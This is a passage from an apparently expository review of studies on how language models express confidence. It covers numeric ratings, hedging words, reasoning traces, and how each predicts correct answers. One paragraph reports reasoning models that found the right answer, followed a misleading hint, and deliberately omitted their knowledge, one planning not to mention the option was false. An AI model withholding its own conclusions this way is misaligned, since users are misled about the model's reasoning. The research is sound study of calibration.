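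The researchers also found that six summaries of the token probabilities together explained 10% of the variation in Gemma's ratings, while activations at the line break explained a further 38%. Intervening at the token just before the answer, which produces the answer's first word, did not affect the rating. But the extra information at the line break didn't make the ratings more accurate. They separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.71, compared with 0.75 for the average token probability, so whatever else the model takes into account isn't mainly better evidence about the facts.

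### What pushes the number up

*Wired for Overconfidence* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2026) looked for the parts of a network that make its ratings too high. The researchers studied two small models, Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, which answered factual questions and then rated their answers from 0 to 99. They replaced each wrong answer in the conversation with the correct one, as if the model had given it, and left everything else the same.

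The rating rose in some cases, as one might expect, but fell sharply in others, and Zhao and colleagues focused on the sharp falls. They measured the model's preference for high numbers as the average raw score it gave to 70, 75, 80, 85, 90 and 99, minus the average for six numbers between 0 and 30. They then traced the change in this preference back through the network's connections.

The inflation came mostly from a small group of components in the middle and later layers, acting at the last token before the number. In Qwen these were nearly all multilayer perceptrons, the blocks in each layer that process one token at a time. In Llama they also included a few attention heads, which bring in information from earlier tokens. Removing 3,000 of the more than half a million connections cut the preference for high numbers by 74% to 79%. Mostly the same components appeared on all three sets of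 questions, which suggests that the inflation is general rather than specific to one kind of question.

These components seem to respond to whether the answer is the model's own. When asked for Henry Feilden's occupation, Qwen answered "architect", but the correct answer is "politician". The researchers tried four kinds of replacement on questions like this one.

| Replacement for the model's wrong answer | Example | Change in preference for high numbers |
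|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | "politician" | −8.5 |
| Another wording of the correct answer | "political leader" | −8.2 |
| Plausible wrong answer | "priest" | −7.7 |
| Unrelated phrase of similar length | "board game" | −8.7 |

A competent assessor would rate "board game" far below "politician" as an occupation. Here the two lowered the preference about equally, so these components apparently support whatever answer the model originally gave. But the researchers selected these questions because the correct answer lowered the rating, so the table can't show that ratings ignore correctness in general. On questions where the correct answer raised the rating, the ten most important components were entirely different.

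Weakening the inflating components reduced Qwen's ECE on one set of questions from 0.49 to 0.11. The same approach worked on a seven-billion-parameter version of Qwen, but nobody has yet shown that it works on a large commercial model. These results are good evidence that the components cause the inflation, but weaker evidence that the corrected numbers are more informative, because lowering every rating would also reduce ECE. In Llama, a simple formula fitted to the stated numbers achieved a slightly lower ECE than the best intervention on the same questions (0.008 against 0.018).

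### Correctness or readiness to commit

If a model's ratings depend heavily on which answer it has chosen, they may predict whether it will stand by that answer better than whether the answer is right. Kumaran (2026) tested this possibility in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*.

The experiment had two phases. In the first, a model answered a question and then, in a separate prompt, rated its answer from 0 to 100 or with one of the ten labels. In the second, the model saw the question and its answer again and chose whether to show the answer to an imaginary user or withhold it and reply "I don't know". The first-phase prompts did not mention this choice. Four models took part without writing a reasoning trace: Gemma 3 27B, Gemma 4 31B, GPT-4o and Qwen 3 235B. They answered factual questions from SimpleQA, which Kumaran had given four answer options each,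 and harder science questions from MMLU-Pro, which had ten options each.

Each rating can now be compared with two outcomes. The usual AUROC compares it with correctness, and a second one measures how well it ranks answers the model kept above those it withheld. Kumaran calls the difference the decision–truth gap:

gap = AUROC for the decision − AUROC for correctness.

The comparison signal was the token probability of the chosen option, which Kumaran calibrated on separate questions.

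Token probabilities predicted correctness better than the stated numbers or the labels did. Their AUROC values ranged from 0.62 to 0.80 across the models and datasets, compared with 0.51 to 0.68 for the stated numbers and 0.53 to 0.65 for the labels. The range for the stated numbers excludes Gemma 4 on MMLU-Pro, where 292 of its 296 usable ratings were 100. The next table gives both AUROC values for SimpleQA.

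| Model | Stated number: correctness | Stated number: decision | Token probability: correctness | Token probability: decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.55 | 0.78 | 0.62 | 0.77 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.66 | 0.62 |
| GPT-4o | 0.60 | 0.84 | 0.74 | 0.84 |
| Qwen 3 235B | 0.62 | 0.88 | 0.73 | 0.67 |

Qwen's stated numbers predicted very well which answers it would withhold, but predicted poorly which answers were wrong. On MMLU-Pro, this gap was 0.20 for GPT-4o's stated numbers and 0.14 for Qwen's, but slightly negative for Gemma 3's. It averaged 0.16 across all 46 combinations of model, dataset, prompt and rating format, including those with the reasoning models described below. For token probabilities, the average gap was close to zero, although the table shows clear gaps for Gemma 3 and GPT-4o. For those two models, token probabilities predicted whether the model would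 withhold an answer about as well as the stated numbers did.

A gap like this can appear even when the number is a well-calibrated estimate of the chance of being right, so it does not prove that the number measures something other than correctness. Suppose a model rates 50 answers at 80% and gets 40 right, and rates another 50 at 60% and gets 30 right. It is perfectly calibrated. If it then withholds every answer rated below 70%, its ratings predict its decisions perfectly, with an AUROC of 1. They predict correctness with an AUROC of only 0.62, because 10 answers in the upper group are wrong and 30 in the lower group are right. The gap is 0.38, larger than any Kumaran found.

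Kumaran tries to solve this problem by removing the part of each rating that token probabilities can explain. For each model and dataset, a straight line predicts the rating from the token probability, and the residual is the actual rating minus the predicted one. Kumaran argues that if ratings are just noisy estimates of correctness, the residuals should be noise and predict neither the decision nor correctness. If ratings contain a separate element of commitment, the residuals should predict the decision but not correctness.

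After Kumaran removed from the labels what the token probabilities could explain, the residuals predicted the decision in all eight combinations of model and dataset, with a median AUROC of 0.64. They predicted correctness no better than chance, with a median of 0.49. The residuals of the stated numbers also predicted the decision better than they predicted correctness in six of the eight combinations. When Kumaran reversed the procedure and removed from the token probabilities what the labels could explain, the residuals still predicted both correctness (0.69) and the decision (0.63).

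This rules out one version of the thresholding explanation, in which the decision depends on good evidence about correctness and the rating is a separate, noisy report of the same evidence. It does not rule out a version in which the model forms a single, partly mistaken impression of how likely its answer is to be right, and bases both the rating and the decision on it. Mistakes in that impression would move the rating and the decision together and be unrelated to correctness, which is the pattern Kumaran found. For example, a false sense of familiarity can lead a quiz contestant to rate an answer highly and stick to it, even while sincerely trying to judge whether it is right. Kumaran's formal model of the rival explanation has the same difficulty, because it applies the threshold to the noisy rating itself. The noise would then help determine the decision, so the residuals should predict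 the decision.

Coarse ratings can by themselves cause higher residuals to go with less accurate answers. Kumaran also gives weight to cases with this pattern, which would be strange if ratings contained extra evidence about the truth. But if nearly every rating is 100, subtracting a prediction that rises with token probability leaves the highest residuals on the answers with the lowest token probabilities. In the extreme case of Gemma 4 on MMLU-Pro, the residuals had an AUROC for correctness of about 0.2, which is about as far below chance (0.5) as the 0.8 for its token probabilities is above it.

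A separate regression avoids that problem by using the labels, the numbers and the token probabilities together. For correctness, the information found only in the ratings typically accounted for just 2% of the variation the regression explained. For the decision, it typically accounted for 34% with whichever rating format did better. Stated confidence and the later decision therefore share something that is missing from the token probabilities and has little to do with being right. It could be called a readiness to commit, but a mistaken belief about correctness fits the behaviour equally well.

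Evidence from inside the models narrows this down only a little. Immediately after Gemma 4 answered, before any mention of withholding the answer, a probe predicted whether the model would later withhold it with an AUROC of 0.94, but predicted whether it was correct with an AUROC of only 0.66. That comparison is somewhat unfair, since the model makes the decision itself, whereas correctness depends on facts it may never have learned. The probe's AUROC for the decision before the model answered is more informative, at only 0.68. Much of what determines the decision appears once the model has an answer to assess, as the work on cached retrieval suggests.

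Kumaran then isolated the direction in Gemma 4's activations that was specific to its ratings and unrelated to token probability. Steering the model towards low confidence along this direction made it withhold more answers. Steering along the direction specific to token probability also changed its decisions, so they seem to depend on both kinds of information. Kumaran did not repeat the test in Gemma 3, where the two directions were too similar to separate cleanly.

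Changing the prompt can easily shift the model's decision to withhold an answer. The standard prompt warned that some questions had no correct option and that it was "better to be safe than sorry". Without the warning, GPT-4o withheld 35% of its SimpleQA answers instead of 72%. The gaps remained about the same, so the ratings still indicated which answers the model would withhold first, but not how many it would withhold.

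Four reasoning models showed a similar pattern on a wider range of questions, including the very difficult Humanity's Last Exam. They used only the labels, and their gap was positive in 15 of 16 combinations, with a median of 0.16. The cause is harder to identify because token probabilities are a poor benchmark for these models. By the time a reasoning model writes its answer, it has usually settled on that answer in its trace, so the answer's token probability is close to 1 whether or not the model was uncertain earlier. The labels predicted correctness better than token probabilities did in four of the seven cases where Kumaran could compare them.

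The two interpretations differ little in practice for a user. If a model gives 1955 as the year Finland joined the United Nations and rates its confidence at 95%, the rating is better evidence that the model will keep giving that date than that the date is correct.

### Thirty models and a lossy channel

Kumaran's comparison of ratings with token probabilities covers few models. *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares the two in 30 open models from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families. Its "linguistic confidence" is a stated score from 0 to 10, not hedging language.

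On eight classification tasks, such as judging whether a sentence is grammatical, the average correlation between the score and the token probability of the chosen option was 0.135, so one accounts for only about 2% of the variation in the other. The relationship looked much stronger when Zhang and colleagues averaged the scores and token probabilities for each combination of model, task and prompt, with a correlation of 0.48 between the means.

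*Are Large Language Models More Honest in Their Probabilistic or Verbalized Confidence?* (Ni, Bi and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar contrast in older models that labelled their answers "certain" or "uncertain". For ChatGPT on one set of questions, the rank correlation between these labels and token probability was 0.22 for individual answers and 0.95 after the researchers sorted the answers into ten groups and averaged each group. Averaging cancels out much of the variation between individual answers, but a user deciding whether to check the date for Finland has only one answer and can't average.

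Zhang and colleagues also compared base models, which have learned only to continue text, with instruction-tuned versions.

| Average over settings | Base models | Instruction-tuned models |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation between score and token probability | 0.118 | 0.172 |
| Distance between score and token probability | 0.241 | 0.271 |
| ECE of the score | 0.191 | 0.287 |

The difference in correlation could be due to chance (p = 0.054), but the rise in ECE almost certainly isn't. Instruction-tuned models tend to give scores near the top of the scale, and their token probabilities also cluster near 1. Some of the difference may come from the prompts, because the base models saw two worked examples with confidence scores, while the tuned models received only instructions about the format. In a separate test, Zhang and colleagues found that a model's scores varied less when the two example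 scores were identical than when they differed slightly.

Adding criticism, praise or even irrelevant text before the question raised the scores and weakened their correlation with token probability. Telling the model to base its score on its internal probabilities made no significant difference. Leaving out the request for a score did not change accuracy and had only limited effects on the token probabilities.

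Zhang and colleagues describe stated confidence as a "lossy channel" between the model's internal confidence and the user. If a model writes 9 both when its token probability is 0.7 and when it is 0.99, the user can't tell the two cases apart. In their regressions, stated scores correlated more strongly with token probability in models whose scores varied more, which fits this account. Those models' scores were also further from the token probability, which is possible because a score can rise and fall at the right times and still be far too high. These are associations, so they don't establish that making a model vary its scores would help.

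A small experiment with GPT-4.1 nano, an inexpensive OpenAI model, suggests that finer scores can carry useful information. The model answered each question 16 times, and a simple majority vote among the answers was right 73.1% of the time. Weighting each vote by one of three confidence levels raised this to 75.3%, and weighting by a score from 0 to 10 raised it to 78.3%.

The lossy channel can't be the whole explanation. When Merdjanovska and colleagues recovered the detail hidden in the number's digits, the AUROC, which measures how well the number separates right answers from wrong ones, rose by less than 0.01. The gain should have been much larger if the number were just a coarse copy of an accurate internal estimate. The part of Kumaran's ratings that token probabilities failed to explain also predicted what the models would do, and a channel that only loses information could not have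 added that information.

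## How a model comes to hedge, or not

A model gives a numeric rating because a prompt asks for one, usually after it has answered. Hedges often appear without any request, and many come before the model has written the answer, as in "I think it was 1955". The wording of a hedge depends partly on the model's uncertainty, but also on the text it learned from, the answers its training rewarded and the instructions in the prompt. Any of these can change the hedge without changing the rating.

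### Habits, rewards and instructions

A model first learns to continue text written by people, who hedge more in some settings than in others. An encyclopedia states a date as fact, while someone on a forum might write "pretty sure it was 1955". A model trained on both can reproduce either tone, whatever probability it assigns to the date.

Later training can also teach a model a tone. *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models* (Gani, Meskin and colleagues, 2026) compared two small instruction-tuned models with versions trained further on long reasoning traces written by another model, DeepSeek-R1. A judge model scored the confidence implied by each step of the text from 0 to 1, and token probabilities served as a proxy for the model's internal confidence. The questions came from AIME, a maths competition, and SuperGPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions.

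| Model and questions | Implied confidence: before | After | Internal proxy: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, AIME | 0.79 | 0.63 | 0.78 | 0.84 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, SuperGPQA | 0.80 | 0.46 | 0.74 | 0.79 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, AIME | 0.97 | 0.75 | 0.96 | 0.87 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, SuperGPQA | 0.96 | 0.58 | 0.91 | 0.82 |

The retrained models wrote with much more hesitation and self-correction. The internal proxy fell far less in Qwen and rose in Llama, so most of the new caution was style, which the models had learned along with the long-trace format. They also wrote roughly ten times as much text, so the comparison is between a short worked solution and a long trace.

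Preference training may instead make a model hedge less in its final answers. People compare pairs of answers, and the model learns to produce answers like the ones they chose. If they prefer "It was 1955" to "I think it was 1955" whenever the date is right, the model learns to drop the hedge, and it will also drop it when the date is wrong. Testing this would require comparing the same model before and after preference training alone. Gani and colleagues studied a different kind of training, so the size of this effect remains uncertain.

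Reasoning training may also make models less likely to express uncertainty in their answers, even though it makes them express a lot of doubt in their reasoning traces. *Thinking Out Loud* (2025) reports that reasoning models replied "I don't know" significantly less often on factual benchmarks, a drawback it attributes to small models in particular.

Instructions can make a model express doubt much more often. *TRAPSBench* (Pramono, Cai and Kulkarni, 2026) tested 16 vision-language models, which answer questions about images or video, on pairs of simulated physics scenes. One item in each pair had a definite answer, and the other was unanswerable because the video hid the outcome or the question made no sense. With a plain prompt, GPT-5 at a high reasoning setting abstained on 10% of the unanswerable items. When the prompt told it to reply "I don't know" if the evidence was insufficient,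 it abstained on 57%, while abstentions on the answerable items rose only from 0.6% to 1.4%. GPT-5 could therefore tell many of the unanswerable items from the answerable ones, but it usually answered both when given the plain prompt.

Getting a model to hedge more precisely is harder than getting it to abstain. Liu and Cohan told four models that they had good access to their own uncertainty signals. In all four, the variation in average internal confidence between different hedges then fell by 29% to 55%.

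### A direction for verbal uncertainty

A model's hedging can change separately from its uncertainty. In *Calibrating Verbal Uncertainty as a Linear Feature to Reduce Hallucinations*, Ji, Yu and colleagues (2025) found that they could change the hedging directly. They asked models short factual questions with a prompt that encouraged expressions of uncertainty, and a judge model scored how much doubt each answer expressed. They then built a steering direction by subtracting the average activations for the least doubtful answers from the average for the most doubtful ones. The Gemma 3 researchers had used much the same method, but Ji, Yu and colleagues took the activations at the last token of the question.

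Adding this direction at every token made the answers more doubtful, and subtracting it made them less doubtful. This worked in Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, and more weakly in Qwen2.5 7B. A direction calculated from one set of questions also worked on two other sets, so it was not tied to particular topics.

Ji and colleagues then compared the doubt in the answers with semantic entropy, an internal proxy based on repeated samples. It groups the sampled answers by meaning and calculates

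H = −Σ pₖ log pₖ,

where pₖ is the probability of the kth meaning. If every sample gives 1955, H is zero. If the probability is split evenly between 1955 and 1952, H is about 0.69. The next table shows the correlation between semantic entropy and the doubt expressed in words, before any steering.

| Model | TriviaQA | NQ-Open | PopQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.59 | 0.38 | 0.05 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.46 | 0.24 | 0.15 |
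| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.57 | 0.31 | 0.08 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.71 | 0.49 | 0.59 |

The words therefore carry some information about the model's uncertainty, but they also vary for other reasons. The lowest correlations are partly due to how semantic entropy works. A model that replies "I don't know" every time has given answers with only one meaning, so its entropy is zero although its words express complete doubt. Llama 3.1 8B refused 43% of the PopQA questions, which must have lowered its correlation. Refusals can't fully explain the low correlations, because Mistral refused only 15% and its correlation was still 0.15.

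The steering results also leave open what the direction represents. Ji and colleagues note that answers expressing doubt without refusing were rare in the original output, so the direction may partly separate answering from refusing. They used it to add doubt where semantic entropy was high but the wording was confident. In Llama 3.1 8B, this cut the share of confident wrong answers from 32.4% to 22.3%. About a third of that drop came from wrong answers that now contained a hedge, and the rest came from refusals. In Qwen, most of the drop came from hedged answers. Steering Llama in a random direction achieved three-quarters of the same reduction on TriviaQA, but only about a third on NQ-Open. The direction affects hedging, but the evidence does not show that it is the only one that does.

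If the hedging in a model's answers can shift while its uncertainty stays the same, a prompt or a round of training could make all its answers sound more cautious without changing its stated numbers. The hedging and the numbers may also form at different times. Ji and colleagues could predict the doubt expressed in an answer from activations at the end of the question, before the model began to answer. In Gemma 3, the rating drew on information that formed after the answer. These were different models, and Ji and colleagues did not collect stated numbers. A direct test would have to steer a model's hedging and then ask it for a rating.

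### Hedging without a request

Many experiments on hedging use prompts that ask for it, but users mostly see what a model writes by default. In *Wrong with Confidence*, Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026) studied this default behavior in five open models, registering their hypotheses before scoring any answers. They asked 142 factual questions in two forms, one complete and one with a key detail missing. For example, a question about Geronimo's tribe became "Of which tribe was this chief?"

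The models gave 75.3% of their wrong answers without a hedge, ranging from 60.8% for Gemma 4 31B to 82.5% for Nemotron 3 Super, so a user who checked only the hedged answers would miss most of the mistakes. The models hedged more often when they were wrong (24.7% of answers) than when they were right (11.1%), and a hedged answer was wrong 64% of the time, compared with 40% for an unhedged one. But most answers had no hedge whether they were right or wrong, so hedging was a poor way to tell them apart, with an AUROC of only 0.56.

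The incomplete questions gave the models an obvious reason for doubt. The models asked for clarification or declined to answer about a third of the time and otherwise guessed. Of the answers they attempted, 52.0% were wrong, compared with 39.1% for complete questions. Yet they hedged 27.3% of their wrong answers to incomplete questions and 22.3% of those to complete ones, a difference that could be due to chance. Only 5.7% of the attempted answers to incomplete questions mentioned the missing context or said what the model had assumed.

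Sadi and colleagues link the guessing to Kalai and colleagues' argument that tests encourage guessing when they score only accuracy, because a wrong answer then scores no lower than "I don't know". This could explain why models guess, but not why they don't hedge their guesses, since "probably 1955" would earn the same mark as "1955".

The settings may have reduced the hedging. The three reasoning models ran at their lowest reasoning setting, the two Gemma models ran with reasoning switched off, and all five were prompted to answer concisely. The results may not apply to models that reason at length.

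The labels are a weaker point. When the two raters first scored the hedges, their agreement had a kappa of 0.498, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. They reread the definitions, scored the answers again and agreed on all 359 that both had scored. Such a sudden change may mean they had settled on a simple rule, which would make the labels consistent but not necessarily close to what readers perceive. The unhedged category also included words such as "likely", which most readers would take as a hedge, so the 75.3% figure is probably too high.

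The study also can't show how many of the unhedged mistakes involved real uncertainty, because Sadi and colleagues had no token probabilities and did not run the repeated-question test they had planned. About a quarter of the questions came from TruthfulQA, which targets common misconceptions, and a model may have little uncertainty about those.

### Whether a hedge keeps its meaning

Occasional hedges would still be useful if each phrase had a stable meaning. Liu, Zong and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Epistemic Markers in Confidence Estimation*, tested this with seven models and seven sets of questions. They prompted the models to use such phrases and scored each phrase by the share of answers containing it that were right. If 80 of a model's 100 answers containing "fairly certain" were right, the phrase scored 0.80. They then checked how well these scores predicted accuracy on new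 questions.

On new questions from the same set, the average ECE was 0.08, about half the 0.17 for the models' stated numbers. When the values came from a different set, the average ECE rose to 0.18. In six of the seven models, the transferred values did worse than the stated numbers, though for Mistral the difference was tiny.

The good result within a set is less impressive than it looks, because the phrases' values came from marked answers, while the stated numbers were not corrected this way. Suppose a model hedged at random and got 80% of one set right. Every phrase would have a value of about 0.80, which would predict the model's accuracy on new questions from that set almost perfectly without helping anyone find the mistakes. On a harder set, where the model was right only half the time, every value would be about 0.30 too high.

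Real hedges come close to this. Across the question sets, the value of a phrase rose and fell with the model's overall accuracy, with an average correlation of 0.76. The ranking of the phrases was also unstable, with an average correlation of 0.21 between sets, and the best model, Qwen2.5 32B, reached only 0.37. Random hedges would give about zero, so a little of the order carried over. More accurate models had more stable rankings, although seven models is a small sample for establishing a trend. For most models, the higher rank correlations in Liu and Cohan's later study depended on the unhedged sentences.

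### Hedging inside a reasoning trace

Gani and colleagues extended the comparison to whole reasoning traces, using seven models and five sets of questions. They split each trace into steps and compared the implied confidence of each step with three internal proxies. The table below gives averages for two of the models. LegalBench is a set of legal reasoning tasks.

| Model and questions | Accuracy | Implied confidence | Hidden-state proxy | Token proxy | Resampling proxy |
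|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-8B, AIME | 0.63 | 0.83 | 0.76 | 0.91 | 0.73 |
| DeepSeek-R1-8B, Humanity's Last Exam | 0.06 | 0.68 | 0.71 | 0.73 | 0.65 |
| QwQ-32B, AIME | 0.87 | 0.75 | 0.89 | 0.80 | 0.79 |
| QwQ-32B, LegalBench | 0.82 | 0.62 | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.81 |
| QwQ-32B, Humanity's Last Exam | 0.11 | 0.55 | 0.82 | 0.61 | 0.70 |

DeepSeek-R1-8B answered 6% of the questions in Humanity's Last Exam correctly, but the average implied confidence of its steps was 0.68. Compared with AIME, its accuracy was 57 points lower and its implied confidence only 15 points lower. These averages measure confidence in the steps, not in the final answers, and a trace can contain many correct steps and still reach a wrong conclusion. Still, the model's wording gave little indication of how often it was wrong. The internal proxies were also high, so they had not detected doubt that the model left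 out of its writing.

QwQ-32B was more accurate than DeepSeek-R1-8B on all five sets of questions, but its reasoning steps sounded less confident on each set.

The proxies often disagree about the same trace because they measure different things. The token proxy measures how concentrated the model's probability is on one next token. It averages −log P over the five most likely tokens, divides the result by 8 and caps it at 1. The score is not a probability of being right: a token with a probability of 96%, followed by four alternatives at 1% each, scores only 0.46. The researchers chose the divisor to fit the range of values in preliminary runs, and a different divisor would change every score.

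The hidden-state proxy combines token probabilities with a measure of how closely each step relates to the one before. It also carries confidence forward:

new confidence = 0.4 × confidence in the current step + 0.6 × previous confidence.

If the running value is 0.9 and the next step scores 0.4, the running value falls only to 0.70, so one doubtful step after a long confident passage has a limited effect.

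The researchers computed the resampling proxy by keeping the trace up to a given step, having the model write the continuation ten times, and counting how many versions were consistent with the original step. This shows whether the model would take the same step again, not whether the step is right or sounds sure. If the earlier text has raised a doubt, most continuations may repeat it, and that agreement will count as confidence.

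In one LegalBench example, QwQ had to decide whether a sentence about powers of attorney overruled an earlier decision. Its trace was hesitant because it lacked details of the earlier case, and the confidence implied by the trace averaged 0.57. The token proxy gave 0.68, the hidden-state proxy 0.73 and the resampling proxy 0.88. A short mistake can be easier to reproduce than a long, correct argument, so it can get a higher resampling score. On a question about where a character would look for a logbook, QwQ reached the wrong answer in three steps and had a resampling score of 1.00, while DeepSeek-R1-8B reached the right answer in 147 steps and scored 0.54.

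Because the scales differ, comparing rankings is safer than comparing levels. Across individual steps, the rank correlation with implied confidence was 0.45 for the token proxy, 0.21 for the hidden-state proxy and 0.16 for resampling. The token proxy may correlate best because it responds to the wording itself, since the next token is often hard to predict where a model hesitates. Two of the proxies were higher than the implied confidence more often than lower, which would mean that traces tend to express less confidence than the model has. But resampling showed an almost even split, and the token proxy's result depends on its divisor.

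### Doubt that does not reach the answer

A final answer can reasonably leave out doubts from the trace if the reasoning has resolved them. If a model wavers between 1952 and 1955 and then finds good evidence for 1955, it doesn't need to hedge. The legal example is more troubling because QwQ gave a fairly settled explanation for its answer without learning anything more about the earlier case.

Pramono and colleagues checked about 100 unsupported answers from each of several vision-language models for doubt that appeared in the reasoning trace but not in the final answer. The reasoning version of Qwen3-VL had the highest rate, at 24%. This figure covers only cases where the model answered when it should have abstained, so it is not the share of all expressed doubts that were left out of its answers. The reasoning version also abstained less often on unanswerable items than the version without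 reasoning (29% against 38%). With Gemini 2.5 Flash, reasoning had the opposite effect and raised abstention from 34% to 49%.

Token probabilities can also stop reflecting doubt, as they did in Kumaran's reasoning models. *When Thinking Hurts* (2026) reports the same loss in two families of vision-language models, though their traces still contained useful signs of uncertainty. Models can also omit other parts of their reasoning from the reply. In *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026), reasoning models received hints pointing to wrong answers. Some worked out the right answer in the trace, then followed the hint and replied with only the chosen letter. One model even planned not to mention that the option was false, "to avoid confusion". Because these experiments concerned hints, they show that such omissions happen but not how often hedges disappear.

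Hesitant words in a trace are also an imperfect record of doubt. *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (2026) located the point in each trace where the model had settled on its answer. "Wait" and "but" were among the most common signs of hesitation both before and after that point, so some of the apparent doubt came when the answer was no longer changing. *SELFDOUBT* (2026), which uses hedges in traces to predict errors, reports that different models hedge with different words, so a word list made for one model may miss doubt in another.

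Users who see only a summary of the trace may not see its hedges. *Structured Thoughts For Improved Reasoning And Context Pruning* (2026) describes a summarizer that reduces each block of reasoning to its main conclusion. Its instructions say to state the outcome directly and concisely, but they don't ask it to preserve uncertainty. If the reasoning wavered between 1952 and 1955 for a page, a summarizer like this could write "Finland joined in 1955". This one was built to shorten a model's own working text, so it doesn't show how much doubt is missing from the summaries companies give their users.

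## Which of the two better predicts a correct answer

A hedge helps a reader if it appears mostly on wrong answers, and a stated number helps if it is lower on those answers. Several studies have scored both against an answer key. Hedges that models wrote when asked were usually better calibrated than their percentages, but no better at separating right answers from wrong ones. Hedges that models added to their answers without being asked did worse, and hedges in reasoning traces did about as well as the numbers.

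### Hedges written on request

In the broadest comparison, Terranova and colleagues gave 23 open models 1,000 multiple-choice questions in each of seven languages. One prompt asked for the answer and a percentage, and another asked for the answer and a hedge, such as "Possibly c". They then used their lookup method to turn each hedge into a Beta distribution. The token probabilities of the answer letters were the best calibrated, followed by sample agreement, the hedges, and finally the percentages.

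If anything, the scoring put hedges at a disadvantage. The ECE calculation places a percentage in one bin but spreads a hedge across every bin its distribution covers. Suppose a model writes "probably" with every answer and gets 70% of them right. Reading "probably" as exactly 0.70 gives an ECE of zero. The Beta(7, 3) curve used earlier has the same mean but puts some weight near 0.5 and some near 0.9, so the ECE rises to about 0.11.

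The choice of models may have put the percentages at a disadvantage. Some of the 23 were base models, and the prompt for percentages contained no worked examples, so a base model could have continued "Confidence:" with almost any number. This may explain why instruction tuning improved the calibration of the percentages here, whereas Zhang and colleagues, who gave their base models examples, found that tuned models' scores were worse calibrated. Some of the percentages were also below 25%, which makes no sense for a model choosing what it considers the best of four options.

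The calibration of the percentages depended heavily on the model's accuracy. A model that writes about 90% for every question would produce this pattern, because its ECE is 90% minus its accuracy. The calibration of the hedges depended more on the language, even after Terranova and colleagues allowed for differences in accuracy.

Tao and colleagues made a similar comparison on short factual questions with no answer options. They tested ten models on SimpleQA and three of the ten on two easier sets, which gives 16 combinations of model and question set. They collected hedges both by asking the question alone and by adding an instruction to hedge when uncertain. Their small network, trained on human ratings, converted the wording to a number. The table gives the averages over the 16 combinations.

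| Source of the confidence | Average ECE | Average AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Wording of ordinary answers | 0.47 | 0.57 |
| Wording after an instruction to hedge | 0.34 | 0.67 |
| Stated number | 0.48 | 0.68 |

Without the instruction, the number separated right answers from wrong ones better than the wording did in 15 of the 16 combinations. The average of 0.57 for ordinary answers is close to the 0.56 that Sadi and colleagues found for unprompted hedging. With the instruction, the wording was better calibrated than the number in 13 combinations, but the number still had the higher AUROC in 10.

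### Better calibrated but no better at finding mistakes

The requested hedges had an ECE 0.14 lower (better) than the numbers and an AUROC 0.01 lower (worse). A difference in average confidence is enough to produce this result. Suppose a model gets 40% of its answers right, its stated numbers average 88%, and its hedges imply 74% on average. If it is overconfident at every confidence level, the ECE is 0.48 for the numbers and 0.34 for the hedges, even if the hedges vary at random. Subtracting 14 points from every number would remove the ECE difference without changing the AUROC.

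Requested hedges therefore have an advantage over the numbers, but anyone with a few hundred answers marked right or wrong can get the same benefit by correcting the numbers directly. Without marked answers, the hedges are the safer guide to how often a model is right overall, at least on difficult questions that models tend to answer overconfidently.

Refusals may account for some of the improvement that came with the instruction to hedge, because telling a model to hedge when uncertain probably makes it refuse more often too. Tao and colleagues treated "I don't know" as zero confidence when they calculated AUROC and excluded it when they calculated ECE. Suppose a model answers 100 questions, implies 70% confidence every time, and gets 40 right. Its ECE is 0.30 and its AUROC is 0.5. If it instead refuses 30 of the questions it would have got wrong and answers the rest exactly as before,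 it is right on 40 of the remaining 70. Its ECE falls to 0.13 and its AUROC rises to 0.75, even though it hedges no differently in the questions it answers.

The averages also hide large differences between models. On SimpleQA, Claude Sonnet 4's requested hedges had an AUROC of 0.82, while its stated numbers were no better than chance at 0.49. For GPT-5, the hedges scored 0.53 and the numbers 0.72. A rule that always relied on the words, or always on the numbers, would have performed near chance on one of these two models. Both date from 2025, and their successors may give different results.

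Token probabilities were the best predictor of a correct answer on multiple-choice questions, but not when Terranova and colleagues repeated the test without the answer options. In the repeat, they used five instruction-tuned models and 500 questions per language, and compared hedges they had asked the models to give with the average probability of the answer's tokens.

| Free-form answers | ECE | AUROC | Share right |
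|---|---|---|---|
| Average token probability | 0.537 | 0.554 | 27.7% |
| Requested hedge | 0.490 | 0.564 | 25.1% |

The hedges did slightly better on both measures, but neither signal was very useful. An ECE of 0.49 is about what a model would get if it gave 74% confidence for every answer and got a quarter of them right. Many exam questions begin "Which of the following" and make little sense without their options, which may partly explain the low accuracy. The test did not include stated percentages, so it doesn't show how they compare with hedges in free-form answers.

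Results from Tao and colleagues suggest that token probabilities can help predict whether a free-form answer is correct, even if they track fluency rather than correctness, as Terranova and colleagues argue. Tao and colleagues tested two open models on three question sets and calculated perplexity, which also summarizes the probabilities of the answer's tokens. In all six cases, perplexity ranked the answers better than the requested hedges did, with an average AUROC of 0.75 against 0.66, but its ECE was worse.

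### Hedges in the reasoning

Most final answers contain one hedge or none, so a great many of them tie. A reasoning trace can contain dozens of hedges, which gives researchers a finer measure. *SELFDOUBT* counts them and calculates a hedge-to-verify ratio,

HVR = h/(v + 1),

where h is the number of hedging words or phrases in the trace and v is the number that signal checking, such as "verify" or "recheck". A trace with six hedges and no checks scores 6, while one with six hedges and two checks scores 2. The ratio assumes that a model which checks its work has dealt with some of its doubts. The method builds a separate word list for each model from 90 of its traces, without needing to know which answers were right.

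The comparison covers seven models and three sets of mostly multiple-choice questions. Each response contained a trace, or a summary of one, and a stated percentage, so the two signals refer to the same answer. The next table shows each model's AUROC averaged over the three sets. The last column is for the two signals added together, as described below.

| Model | Hedge-to-verify ratio | Stated number | Combined |
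|---|---|---|---|
| GPT OSS 120B | 0.79 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| GPT OSS 20B | 0.75 | 0.78 | 0.79 |
| Qwen3 14B | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.79 |
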